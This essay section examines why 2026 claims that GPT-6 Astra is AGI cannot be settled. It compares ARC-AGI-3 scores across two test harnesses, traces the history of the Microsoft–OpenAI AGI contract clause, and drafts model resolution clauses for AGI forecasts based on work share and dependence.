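Members of a panel without a shared definition could agree about everything a model does and still vote differently on whether it is AGI. Musser interviewed researchers in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field of AGI research, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need. LEAP reduces this problem by giving its panelists a definition.

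### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

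AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a test or a threshold. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, but that description doesn't include a test either.

Huang had already declared AGI in March. TechSpot notes that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw that time, and Astra in September. Nvidia had a financial interest in the claim because it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and its chips had trained the model. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make Huang wrong. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just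 Barely Competent*.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had agreed beforehand what score on any of these would count as AGI. For Turing's imitation game, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, and Astra had not been tested directly on some of the other abilities. The society concluded that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test.

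The comparison also shows why an AGI claim must specify which system it refers to. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. A correct proof would therefore demonstrate the abilities of OpenAI's models as a group, but not those of Astra alone.

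### One model, two scores

People most often cited a result from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that tests how well AI learns unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model remembers.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

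| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a forecaster had set the threshold for AGI at 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would meet it with the Provider Adapter harness but not with the standard one. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

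There are good arguments for both. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. On that view, Astra falls short. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, objects that the standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. People who play the games remember their earlier thoughts, so OpenAI's version is a reasonable way to compare a finished product with a person.

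A custom harness may also do part of the work. The software project Strands Agents reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Such a score measures the model and the software together, which is right for judging what AI can do for a business, but a comparison of two models must use the same harness for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

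"Human level" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a score of 48% or nearly 100%. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but the score also depends on how few moves a player needs. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If the private games are about as hard as the public ones, Astra beats the average tester with either harness.

A published score can change. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found changes to five results. The page first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% by 5:20 that afternoon, and later as 4.2% again. A bet on a rate below 3% would have been settled differently depending on when the judge checked the page.

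A test can also become too easy within months. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize had recorded scores on ARC-AGI-3 of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize said when it introduced the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not later claim that Astra was AGI. The test consists of games with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

A rule based on a fixed test should specify, as well as the test and the pass mark, the harness, the spending limit, the number of attempts, who runs the test and which published result counts.

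### Astra under the three families

Aguilera Briones examined a similar claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, and not under DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks score or Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions because evidence about AI replacing labour was missing.

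Astra changes part of that assessment. In the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, which is strong evidence that it learns efficiently in simple games. The table shows the status of the September claim under each family as of December 2026.

| Family | Evidence that would decide it | Evidence available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Independent results on every part of a fixed set of tests | High scores on many separate tests, with gaps in coverage | Met under loose definitions, not shown under strict ones |
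| Work share | Graded samples from a base-year basket, or trials of whole jobs | Epoch AI's trial, with no finished work up to an employee's standard | Probably not met |
| Dependence | Output of AI alone compared with output of people alone | Estimates of what people would lose without AI | Parity not shown; self-sufficiency not met |

Astra finished none of the 11 tasks in Epoch AI's trial, which suggests that it couldn't do "most" of the work at that organisation, the kind of threshold used in work-share definitions. Other employers may have easier work, so deciding whether Astra could do most of the work in the whole economy would require a much broader sample.

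Dependence is hard to judge because there is no evidence of what AI produces without human help. METR estimated how much AI speeds up progress at Anthropic, but the company still has its staff, and the estimates concern different models. Self-sufficiency is easier to judge, because people still operate the mines, chip factories and power stations on which AI relies. Astra could not sustain itself without those people.

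### When the definition carried money

Microsoft and OpenAI had more reason than most to agree on a test for AGI, because their contracts once made valuable rights depend on it. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces the terms from 2019 onwards. The original contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Its definition of AGI, quoted in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, is almost the same as the one in OpenAI's charter.

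| Agreement | How to decide whether AGI exists | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profits | The same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel verifies it | Revenue payments, exclusivity and rights to research methods |
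| April 2026 | No procedure announced | Payments no longer depend on it |

Checking whether the profit threshold has been met requires a forecast, because according to a report Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits. An accountant can add up past profits, but the two companies could disagree about a forecast of future ones.

The amount might also have changed. The reported threshold was the maximum profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned to receive $92 billion from an investment of about $13 billion. From 2025, this target was to rise by 20% a year on top of inflation, according to California Insider. Four such increases would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold followed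 the investors' entitlement, the profit AI had to generate to qualify as AGI would have risen sharply each year.

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in whether AGI was declared. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical. In October 2025 the companies agreed to let an independent panel verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that the revenue share would end once the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came earlier.

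The panel stopped OpenAI from deciding alone, but the announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply. It also gave the panel no power to act unless OpenAI first declared AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and procedure were unchanged, then dropped the link between AGI and payments two months later. Under the current terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at a rate of 20% according to Quartz (2026). The payments are "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

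Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. This is clearly true of the payments, so Brockman's statement in September did not affect them. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have started a dispute over a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. The companies avoided that risk by replacing the definition with a date and a maximum sum, both of which an accountant can check. The April announcement doesn't mention the panel or the rights to research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether AGI still matters for those rights.

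### Forecasts that nobody can score

Many public forecasts of AGI have no procedure for deciding whether they came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, includes the forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. At the end of 2027, someone who agrees with Brockman could say that AGI had arrived more than a year early, while someone who uses LEAP's definition could look at the same systems and say that the forecast had failed.

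The judge's decision can greatly change a forecaster's accuracy score. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the judge decided the definition had been met by then, and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the judge decided it hadn't.

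Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a forecast in August 2026 about a system that he would call AGI. This wording at least identifies a judge, but the judge is Altman himself, and his company would benefit if he decided that the system was AGI. He could also change his standard without anyone being able to show it. Altman could make the forecast testable by writing down the tasks that the system must do and asking someone else to check whether it can do them.

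### A model clause for a work-share criterion

The following clause would resolve the forecast "By the end of 2030, AI will be able to do 90% of the remote work that American employers paid people to do in 2024."

1. **Base year.** The basket contains the tasks in the 2024 edition of O*NET that people can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection. The organisers fix the list at the start. They weight each task by total pay in 2024, using official wage and employment figures and a survey of how long workers spend on it.
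2. **Data source.** An independent testing organisation draws 1,000 tasks at random, giving tasks with more total pay a higher chance of selection. It turns each into a complete assignment, with the necessary files and software and a colleague who can answer questions. Developers do not see the assignments before the test.
3. **System and cost.** The AI must be on public sale. The testers record its version, harness and settings before they start. It gets one attempt at each assignment, with no human help beyond the colleague's answers, and may cost no more than people earned for the same work in 2024, adjusted for inflation.
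4. **Pass mark.** Three experienced workers grade each result without knowing whether a person or AI produced it. The AI passes an assignment if at least two of them would accept the work without repairs, and meets the criterion if it passes at least 900 assignments.
5. **Judge.** Each side of the bet names one person, and those two choose a third. None may work for an AI company or own shares in one. The three check that the testers followed the rules and publish the verdict with the grades.
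6. **Ambiguous cases.** Work that the graders cannot assess counts as a failure. If the AI passes between 882 and 918 assignments, the result is within the margin of error, so the testers draw another 1,000 and the combined share decides. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the forecast is void, not false.

The testers should also give 100 assignments to people and mix the results with the AI's work. If the graders reject more than ten of the people's assignments, their standard is higher than what employers get from people, and a new group should grade everything again.

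### A model clause for a dependence criterion

A dependence clause should directly compare what people produce without AI with what AI produces without people. It should not rely on which of the two a company would prefer, because no company faces that choice. The direct comparison would resolve the forecast "By the end of 2030, AI working alone will produce more valuable software than people working without AI."

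1. **Base year.** The projects must be of kinds that the participating firms paid people to do in 2025. Human teams must have the same number of people, and as much experience, as the firms' typical teams that year.
2. **Data source.** At least ten firms supply 30 pairs of similar projects. A coin toss assigns one project in each pair to people without generative AI and the other to AI without people. The human teams first practise without AI for four weeks, then both sides have 12 weeks.
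3. **Limits.** The AI may cost no more than the human team's pay. After the initial instructions, people may stop the AI for safety or legal reasons, but may not guide or correct it.
4. **Pass mark.** Eight weeks after delivery, managers from other firms estimate the value of each project in dollars and subtract the cost of repairs. They don't know who did the work. The criterion is met if the AI's projects are worth more on average and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
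5. **Judge.** An auditor with no financial interest in any AI developer checks the assignments, costs and ratings, and publishes the verdict.
6. **Ambiguous cases.** An AI project that people have to stop counts as worth nothing. If a firm withdraws after the coin toss, the managers value both projects as they stand. If the confidence interval includes zero, the verdict is "not shown", and the firms may repeat the trial once a year until the deadline.

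The trial would probably detect parity late. If the difference within a pair typically varies by 60% of an average project's value, 30 pairs give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so AI that was only 10% better than people would usually fail to meet the criterion. Using 120 pairs would reduce the margin to about 11 points but cost four times as much.
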